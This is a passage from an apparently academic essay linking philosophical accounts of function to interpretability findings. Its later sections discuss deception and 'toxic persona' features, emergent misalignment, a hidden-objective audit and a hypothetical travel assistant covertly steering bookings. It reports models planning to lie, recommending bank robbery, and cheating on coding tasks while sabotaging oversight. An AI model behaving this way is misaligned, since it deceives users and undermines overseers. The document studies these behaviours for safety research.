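The output is always *x*, which comes from the third unit. The first unit also holds *x*, but it is disconnected, so it doesn't affect the output. The second unit could change the output, but it is dormant because its activation is always zero.

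Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). We patch in activations from an input of 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first and second units. This changes the sum of those two units from 1 to 5 and leaves the difference between them at 1. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We have only used the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second one, although the result makes it look as if we have found the direction that carries the input.

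Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They searched an MLP block in layer 8 for a direction that would reverse the model's preference between the two names, and measured how much of the preference each patch removed:

share removed = 1 − (logit difference after patching ÷ logit difference before)

| What they patched | Share removed |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% |
| The direction in the MLP block | 46.7% |
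| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, so the large effect of one direction within the block is suspicious. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. The block has plenty of room for disconnected directions because its 3,072 neurons write only 768 numbers to the residual stream. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test easily.

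Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as discoveries about how networks represent information. Patching the direction in the MLP block switched the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, and they interpret this as finding nothing there. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts often share a signal, so a part can matter without being able to switch the answer on its own.

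Wu and colleagues also argue that the test would reject the third unit of the small network, which does carry the input. After they remove the disconnected part of its direction, patching raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. But they did not rescale the remaining vector to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of patching requires. With the vector rescaled, the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again. The suspicious direction also passes the rescaled test, because a network with one output has only one direction that affects that output. The example is therefore too simple to show whether the test is reliable.

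The two groups agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. Makelov and colleagues accept that the division into disconnected, dormant and working directions is artificial in the small network, because rotating the basis used to describe the hidden layer could swap their roles. But in GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from parts that the architecture keeps separate, such as the MLP block and the residual stream.

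On Cummins's definition, a dormant direction has no role in the choice of "Mary", because it is not part of how the intact model makes that choice. It does have a role in how the model responds to the patch. On the selected-effect account, a direction that was dormant throughout training produced no effect that training could have favoured. But a direction that is dormant on sentences about names may be active on other text, so researchers would have to check a much wider range of text before concluding that it has no function.

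### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find directions without deciding in advance which features to look for. For an activation vector **x**, the autoencoder computes

**f** = σ(W_enc **x** + **b**_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec **f** + **b**_dec

The vector **f** lists the activations of the autoencoder's units, and σ (sigma) keeps most of them at zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction that belongs to one unit. The reconstruction **x̂** is a weighted sum of the directions of the active units, plus a constant vector **b**_dec. Training minimises

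loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × S(**f**)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and S penalises using many units, for example by adding up their activations. A larger λ (lambda) means fewer active units but a worse reconstruction.

This penalty can favour units that the network does not use. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could have six units, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one could have nine, one for each combination. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one. Using both to represent a blue square gives a penalty of λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ. A single "blue square" unit needs an activation of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty favours the combination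 even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 small. They took the directions from an autoencoder with 49,152 units and trained a second autoencoder on them, which could often split them into simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, split into science, famous people, German, space and astronomy, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. The second autoencoder accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the directions.

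Leask and colleagues also moved units from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some carried information that the smaller autoencoder had missed, such as a unit for the phrase "make sure". Others were more specific versions of units the smaller one already had, a pattern called feature splitting. In an earlier study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, one unit for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger autoencoder. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single autoencoder size gives the right list of units, and recommended choosing a size to suit the task.

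Even among autoencoders of the same size, the list of features depends on the random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in those weights. They matched each unit in one with a unit in the other, and called a pair shared if the vectors that activated the two units and the directions they wrote were both similar enough. The autoencoders shared only 42 per cent of their units when trained on activations from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and about 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders were larger.

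Many of the unshared units were easy to interpret, so we can't dismiss them all as noise. Overlap increased with longer training and with an older type of autoencoder that penalises the sum of the activations. The amount of overlap therefore depends as much on the method as on the network. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the units as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features that the network "truly" uses.

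Either list may contain directions with causal-role functions, which researchers can check by intervening on them. Selected-effect functions depend on which training process we mean. A unit of the autoencoder exists because it helped to reconstruct activations, but the autoencoder was created after the language model had finished training. To show that the model's own training selected for the feature, researchers would have to find the model weights that write or read along its direction and trace how they changed during training.

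### Several circuits for one task

Circuits have the advantage of including the connections between parts, but researchers can find several for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for sets of connections that could choose "Mary" over "John" with every other connection set to zero. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name every time. They had only 96 connections in common, or 4.1 per cent of all those in either circuit. (Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.)

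The researchers ran the search 20 times, and only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Other search methods also gave unstable results. One found different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it examined the heads, and another did when they replaced the names in the sentences. Circuits overlapped much more when the search had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every token, instead of just the preference for one name. This suggests that part of the instability comes from choosing such a narrow capacity to explain.

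Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits are not backups like the backup name movers, because they are all active in normal operation. But the evidence doesn't show that they work independently. When the researchers removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the second circuit needs the 96 connections it shares with the first, or the model's other remaining connections interfere with it.

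A circuit can also perform a task in isolation by doing something it doesn't do in the intact model. Chen and colleagues found a chain of just three connections that chose the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP block and L10H7 to the output. L10H7 is the copy-suppression head, which normally attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit.

The likely explanation is that the isolated head receives nothing from which to compute useful queries and keys, so it attends equally to every token. It then suppresses "John" more than "Mary", simply because "John" occurs twice. The full model doesn't depend on this chain, since breaking any one of its connections left accuracy above 99 per cent. (Removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent, which the loss of the chain alone cannot explain.)

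The researchers also found good circuits without any of the three connections, but only after they separated the sentences by the order of the names. If "Mary" always comes first, a circuit can get every answer right by outputting the first name in the sentence, without detecting that "John" is repeated. These circuits may therefore have a simpler capacity than the one we wanted to explain.

To have a causal-role function, a circuit must contribute to the task in the intact network, not just be able to do it alone. The selected-effect account leads to the same requirement, because ordinary training never ran these circuits in isolation and so cannot have favoured them for what they do alone.

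### Dividing up the weights

Neuron activations, directions and autoencoder features describe what happens while a network processes an input. Those activations are gone when the next input arrives. Gradient descent changes the weights, and only the weights last from one training step to the next. Researchers therefore usually label things that training cannot retain.

Millikan's derived functions offer one way to deal with the mismatch. If training favoured certain weights because they produce a signal for French text, the signal could derive its function from those weights, as a chameleon's new pattern derives its function from the mechanism that produced it. But we would still need to know which weights belong together.

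Parameter decomposition tries to find out. In the first version, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, reasoned that gradient descent "etches" a network's mechanisms into its weights, so researchers should look for them there. They split all the weights into components, each of which may extend across several layers, and trained these components to meet three conditions:

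- They add up to the original weights.
- As few of them as possible are needed for any one input.
- Each is as simple as possible.

The weights that store a fact in a network, such as that the sky is blue, might be scattered over many neurons. Removing them should change the output only when the network uses that fact. Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, up to a small error.

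*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains how a later version, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, made the method more practical by using smaller pieces. Each piece is an outer product of two vectors, **u** and **v**. It measures how much of the layer's input lies along **v** and writes that amount along **u**, so it has no effect when the input has no component along **v**.

These pieces have the same mathematical form as individual training updates. In basic gradient descent, the update to a weight matrix from one example, at one position in the text, is

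change in W = −η **δ** **x**ᵀ

where **x** is the layer's input, **δ** (delta) lists the slopes of the loss for the layer's outputs, and η is the step size. This is the earlier rule for a single weight, written for the whole matrix. The final matrix is the random starting matrix plus an enormous number of such updates.

But the same matrix can be divided in many ways, so the pieces that researchers find are not a record of the updates. Suppose a layer copies two numbers, (*a*, *b*), unchanged. We could divide it into one piece that copies *a* and another that copies *b*. Or one piece could write the average of the numbers in both places, while the other adds (*a* − *b*)/2 to the first place and subtracts it from the second. If only one number is ever non-zero, the first division needs one piece per input and the second needs two. If the numbers are always equal or opposite, the reverse is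 true. The choice of division therefore depends on the inputs, even though the weights are the same.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version, with a much stricter ablation test, to a language model with 67 million parameters. An algorithm searches for the combination of supposedly unused pieces whose full or partial removal would do the most damage, and the output must stay nearly the same even after that removal. The three-connection chain in GPT-2 passes a weaker test, in which researchers switch off everything else at once.

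The researchers report that many pieces in the attention layers span several heads and have specific, interpretable roles. They also used what they learned to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. This is good evidence for causal-role functions, at least in a small model.

Parameter decomposition helps the selected-effect account by proposing parts that are groups of weights, which can persist and change because of their effects, as the account requires. It doesn't show that training selected those groups, because it analyses the weights only after training. The components also have to account for whatever remains of the random starting weights, which training did not select.

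Researchers could connect the two by looking for a piece in earlier checkpoints. With **u** and **v** scaled to length one, its strength at training step *t* is

strength = **u**ᵀ W_t **v**

Researchers could also ablate the component at each checkpoint and measure how the loss changes. If the component grew stronger while it was lowering the loss, that would support the claim that training favoured it. A component that formed before it became useful would be more like a by-product.

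### Is there a right unit?

Some researchers hope to find canonical units, Leask and colleagues' term for units that are unique, complete and indivisible. Functions would then belong to those units. Neurons and autoencoder features do not meet this standard. Parameter components may come closer, but Bushnaq and colleagues note that one must first accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy examples.

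Another view is that the right unit depends on the question. Mueller and colleagues recommend whole layers for finding roughly where a computation happens, and finer units for explaining how it works. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same idea to weights, recovering only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data. This view fits Cummins's account, because a heart and one of its muscle fibres can both have functions in circulation. But it doesn't make every division equally good, since the dormant direction in the small network has no role in copying the input at any level of detail.

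The selected-effect account leaves less choice about what can bear a function, since a bearer must be something that training could act on. Bearers can still exist at more than one level. A single weight, a neuron's incoming weights and a component spread over several heads could all have functions, provided that training favoured each for its effects.

A third view is that only the whole network has functions, because its computations are too spread out to divide. Shea assigns stabilised functions to the whole system but leaves room to analyse what the parts contribute. If the parts had no distinct roles, it would be hard to explain why ablating induction heads can reduce a model to chance on a task when ablating as many random heads has little effect. A part can also have a function without being indispensable, as Cummins's example of the left kidney shows.

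## What function claims show about deception, personas and hidden objectives

A component can have a causal-role function without having a selected-effect function, and the two can differ when it has both. Pluralists see no conflict in this, because they think the causal-role account explains how a system works and the selected-effect account explains why a part is there. Godfrey-Smith defended this view in 1993, recommending that we accept both senses of "function" and keep them strictly apart.

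His example was myelin, the fatty layer around some nerve fibres. Someone who says that myelin's function is to let signals travel efficiently over long distances may be explaining why nerve fibres have myelin at all, or how efficient signals help the brain do complicated things. We can't tell which from the sentence alone.

Godfrey-Smith also argued against merging the two senses. The philosopher Philip Kitcher had proposed that a part has a function if it helps a designed system meet some demand, even if nothing selected that particular part. The designer may be natural selection. Godfrey-Smith replied with the example of fruit flies. Heat speeds up a fly's development and makes the adult smaller, and small flies dry out more easily. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot areas are also humid, so flies are small only where small size is safe. In Puerto Rico, the hot areas are dry, and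 the same chemistry makes flies small where they need to be large. The chemistry helps explain how the Middle Eastern flies cope with their surroundings, but they benefit from it by luck and don't have it because it helps them cope.

In *How to be a function pluralist*, Garson argues for using more than one sense of "function" within each discipline. He rejects the idea of giving each science its own sense to avoid confusion, for example selected effects for evolutionary biology and causal roles for neuroscience. Interpretability research fits his view, since researchers have asked both what a single attention head contributes and why training produced it.

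The main objection to pluralism is that it makes it easy to support a function claim in one sense and then draw conclusions that follow only in the other. For myelin this would probably do little harm, because the claims in both senses are likely to be true. It could do more harm when someone has to decide whether a model with a feature labelled "deception" is safe.

### Features for deception

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic searched for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. They trained three sparse autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million units, on activations from the middle of the model. They found features for secrecy, treacherous turns and hiding one's strength while biding one's time. Many of the passages that activated these features most were about people, such as a character who had waited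 years for revenge.

The researchers then clamped some of the features, holding each one's activation at a chosen value while the model ran. When they set the secrecy feature to five times the highest activation they had observed, the scratchpad where the model wrote out its reasoning contained a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

In another experiment, they asked the model to forget a word. A transformer cannot do this on request, but the unaltered model claimed to have forgotten it. When they clamped a feature for internal conflict to twice its observed maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

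These experiments show that the features can affect whether the model tells the truth. They are weaker evidence about why the unaltered model says false things. An activation five times the observed maximum may never occur in ordinary use, so the secrecy feature may not normally play the role it has in the clamped model. In the forgetting experiment, the model made a false statement by default, but the researchers corrected it by strengthening other features, not by removing its cause. It would be better evidence to find the secrecy feature active when the unaltered model deceives someone, and then show that ablating the feature makes the deception less likely.

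A feature's activity alone isn't enough to establish its function either. Templeton and colleagues also examined how the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose ablation most affected the answer.

Training could have favoured a deception feature without rewarding the model for deceiving anyone. In the passage "'Your money is perfectly safe,' the banker lied. He had already", a feature that registers the banker's dishonesty might raise the probability of "spent" from 10 to 50 per cent. If "spent" is the next word, the loss on it would fall from about 2.3 to 0.7. Pre-training would then favour the weights behind the feature because they help predict stories about liars. Templeton and colleagues expected pre-training to encourage such features because the training data must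 have included countless stories of people betraying one another. Nobody has traced how these particular features developed, so helping to predict such stories is a plausible but not established selected-effect function.

The clamping experiment therefore does not show that training gave Claude a feature for lying to its users. Even if the feature formed because it helped predict novels, it may not be harmless. A feature can acquire new effects after it forms, as insect wings may have done, so this one could later contribute to lies in conversation.

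Templeton and colleagues warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. They also found that questions such as "How do you feel?" activated a feature for AI systems that become self-aware and threaten humanity. They cautioned that this doesn't imply malicious goals, because a model might use such a feature to explain that its training made it harmless.

If further experiments established that the secrecy feature contributes to ordinary deception, developers could expect less deception if they suppressed it. Its selection history would also give them a reason to think that a monitor based on the feature may raise false alarms on fiction. But we still wouldn't know whether the model aims to deceive people, since the feature might only affect how it answers when a prompt already calls for secrecy.

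Later work has linked such features to broader changes in behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned versions of four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful advice amplified features related to deception and manipulation. In Qwen2.5-7B, strengthening a feature labelled "Machiavellian Strategist" made 16.25 per cent of answers misaligned. However, the test counted harmful answers in general, so it doesn't show that the feature specifically produces deception.

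### Persona features

Vetter and colleagues were following up a 2025 discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). (This is not the Wang who studied the Mary-and-John circuit.) They produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 questions for each. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

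They searched for the features responsible as follows:

- They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million units on GPT-4o's activations, using text from its pre-training data.
- They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and used the average rise in activation to pick 1,000 candidate units.
- They steered the original model with each candidate, meaning that they added a multiple of the unit's direction to the model's activations.
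- They kept the ten units that produced the most misalignment while no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent, and checked that steering the other way reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The unit with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The size of the increase in its activation distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Its activation had already risen substantially when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero.

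Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, partly replicated these findings in two smaller models. Vetter and colleagues then added a control in three of their models, comparing the features they had chosen by meaning with 50 random features from the same pool of amplified features. In Gemma 2 9B, steering with a chosen feature made 4.63 per cent of answers misaligned on average, compared with 0.06 per cent for a random feature. Steering with the strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning had produced at most 35 per cent.

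This is good evidence that some of the features can cause misaligned answers. But a feature that can cause them in the original model may not be what causes them after fine-tuning. In two of Vetter and colleagues' models, steering against the strongest feature did not restore good behaviour across subjects. The amount by which fine-tuning had amplified a feature also didn't predict how strongly steering with it affected the answers.

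Fine-tuning also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" unit whose activation fell more than any other's in the misaligned models. Strengthening this unit brought the models' misalignment score below 1 per cent. The misaligned answers may therefore result partly from the loss of the usual persona, as well as from the rise of a toxic one.

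### Did fine-tuning give the features a new function?

Wang and colleagues suggest that pre-training may have taught the model many personas, and that fine-tuning amplified the bad ones because they made the bad answers in the training data more probable. A simplified calculation shows why this could happen so readily. Suppose a toxic persona gives a certain harmful word a probability of 50 per cent, and the ordinary assistant gives it 1 per cent. If the toxic persona has a weight of *w* in the model's prediction, then

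probability of the harmful word = 0.5*w* + 0.01(1 − *w*)

Raising *w* from 0.01 to 0.5 increases the probability from about 1.5 per cent to 25.5 per cent and reduces the loss from 4.2 to 1.4. It also makes thousands of other harmful answers more probable, whereas learning a false fact about brakes would help only with questions about brakes.

On this explanation, fine-tuning reused a feature and favoured it for a new effect. This is close to Dretske's account of learning, in which an existing state gains control over behaviour. But the rat's state gained control because it indicated a tone. When every training answer is bad, fine-tuning does not need a feature that distinguishes one situation from another, so it favours the persona for what it produces rather than for what it indicates.

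Vetter and colleagues found some evidence of reuse. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the persona features, and the top documents included many stories about villains and domination. They then fine-tuned models on the highest-ranking human-written text. These models gave misaligned answers at most 4.58 per cent of the time, and the model that reached that rate gave incoherent answers 32 per cent of the time. They also used a language model to turn the same material into questions and answers. Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned on these, gave misaligned answers 10.42 per cent of the time and incoherent answers less than 10 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on questions and answers based on random documents produced 3.96 per cent misaligned answers.

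Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, which would explain why more stories about villains weren't enough. But they couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the wording of machine-written text made the difference. They also used a public collection of documents instead of the models' pre-training data, so they didn't show that such stories created the features.

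The method could also easily have missed a feature that first appeared during fine-tuning, because Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pre-training text, expecting the important features to have formed by then. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that comparing activations in their own version of the method reveals only which existing features grew stronger or weaker.

If the explanation by reuse is right, the persona's direction and the weights that activate it when the model answers as an assistant have different functions. The direction may have the older function of helping to predict what villains say. The changes that fine-tuning made to the weights have the newer function of producing bad advice. Recommending bank robbery is a by-product, however harmful, and not a function of either, because the fine-tuning data contained only car advice. In Sober's terms, there was selection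 for bad advice about cars, which resulted in selection of a broadly malicious persona.

Researchers could test this by suppressing the persona direction throughout fine-tuning. If the model then learned to give bad advice more slowly, or not at all, that would support the claim that fine-tuning amplifies the persona because it helps the model give such advice. Helena Casademunt and colleagues have proposed a related technique, ablating unwanted concepts during fine-tuning, to control what a model learns.

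A model can suggest robbing a bank by imitating an evil character one answer at a time, without working towards any of the character's ends. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Given the feature's role, steering against it should reduce suggestions like robbing a bank. The explanation by selection adds a reason why bad car advice affected answers about money. It also leads us to expect that the change will be easy to reverse, because fine-tuning had to change only when the persona appears. In one case it was: Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned model on correct code for just 35 steps, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent.

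### A known objective

Researchers can check function claims more directly if they know what training rewarded. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic audited a model the company had deliberately trained toward a hidden objective. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their task was easier than many audits would be, because they already knew which misbehaviour to look for and could compare the model before and after a brief fine-tuning.

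Suppose developers reward a travel assistant for getting users to book with a certain airline, and penalise it for admitting the preference. Auditors who don't know this find a feature that is active whenever the airline is among the options. When they ablate the feature, the assistant recommends the airline in 30 per cent of cases instead of 80, so the feature has a role in the recommendations.

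Next, the developers tell the auditors about the reward. That makes it plausible that training favoured the feature because it promoted the airline, but doesn't prove it. The feature may have existed before the reward, because the airline's name is common in text. The auditors could train another copy of the model without the reward. If the feature has the same effect in that copy, the reward doesn't explain the effect.

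Several explanations could remain even if the effect appears only in the rewarded model. For example, the feature may promote short flights, and the airline may always have had the shortest flight in the training examples. To test this, the auditors would have to offer the assistant a long flight with this airline and a short one with a rival.

We also can't assume that a model acquires exactly the objective that its developers rewarded. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real programming tasks. These models scored 0 per cent on the main test of misalignment, but they deceived people and sabotaged oversight more than before, and the toxic-persona unit was more active. Someone who knew only about the reward for cheating might not have expected the sabotage, while someone who saw only the unit's activity might have wrongly predicted malicious answers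 on the main test.

Developers look inside models partly because a model with a hidden objective may behave well whenever someone tests it. But Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

### From a component's function to a model's goal

A part can have a function on either account without the whole system having the corresponding goal. A flower's scent may be there because it attracted bees, but the plant need not have the goal of attracting them. Cholesterol has a role in heart disease, but a body with heart disease isn't trying to block its arteries. Similarly, the travel assistant's feature could have been selected for promoting an airline, and still promote it, in a model that has only a habit of naming that airline.

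Goldstein and Levinstein hold that having beliefs and desires requires both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. For language models, they think the important question is whether the outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. In 2024 they found models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

Butlin's account also requires more than components with functions for a system to have goals. He argues that reinforcement learning can give a whole system goals but supervised learning cannot. By that standard, GPT-4o did not acquire a malicious goal from supervised fine-tuning on bad advice, even though the result looked malicious. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning in the reasoning model o3-mini. On Butlin's view, that model could have a goal, but the obvious candidate is producing answers that the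 grader would count as incorrect, because the researchers rewarded this. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning, which is evidence about the character they adopted but not about their goals.

To test whether the travel assistant pursues bookings for its airline, the auditors could block its usual way of getting them, for example by asking for a flight on a date when the airline has none. An assistant that only has a habit of recommending the airline would probably suggest another company. One that pursues bookings might suggest changing the date or exaggerate the risk of a rival's flights being delayed.

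The auditors would need to know the training history, because the developers might have rewarded each of these tricks separately. If the tricks were new and ablating the same feature stopped all of them, the auditors would have much better evidence that the feature helps the assistant pursue a goal.
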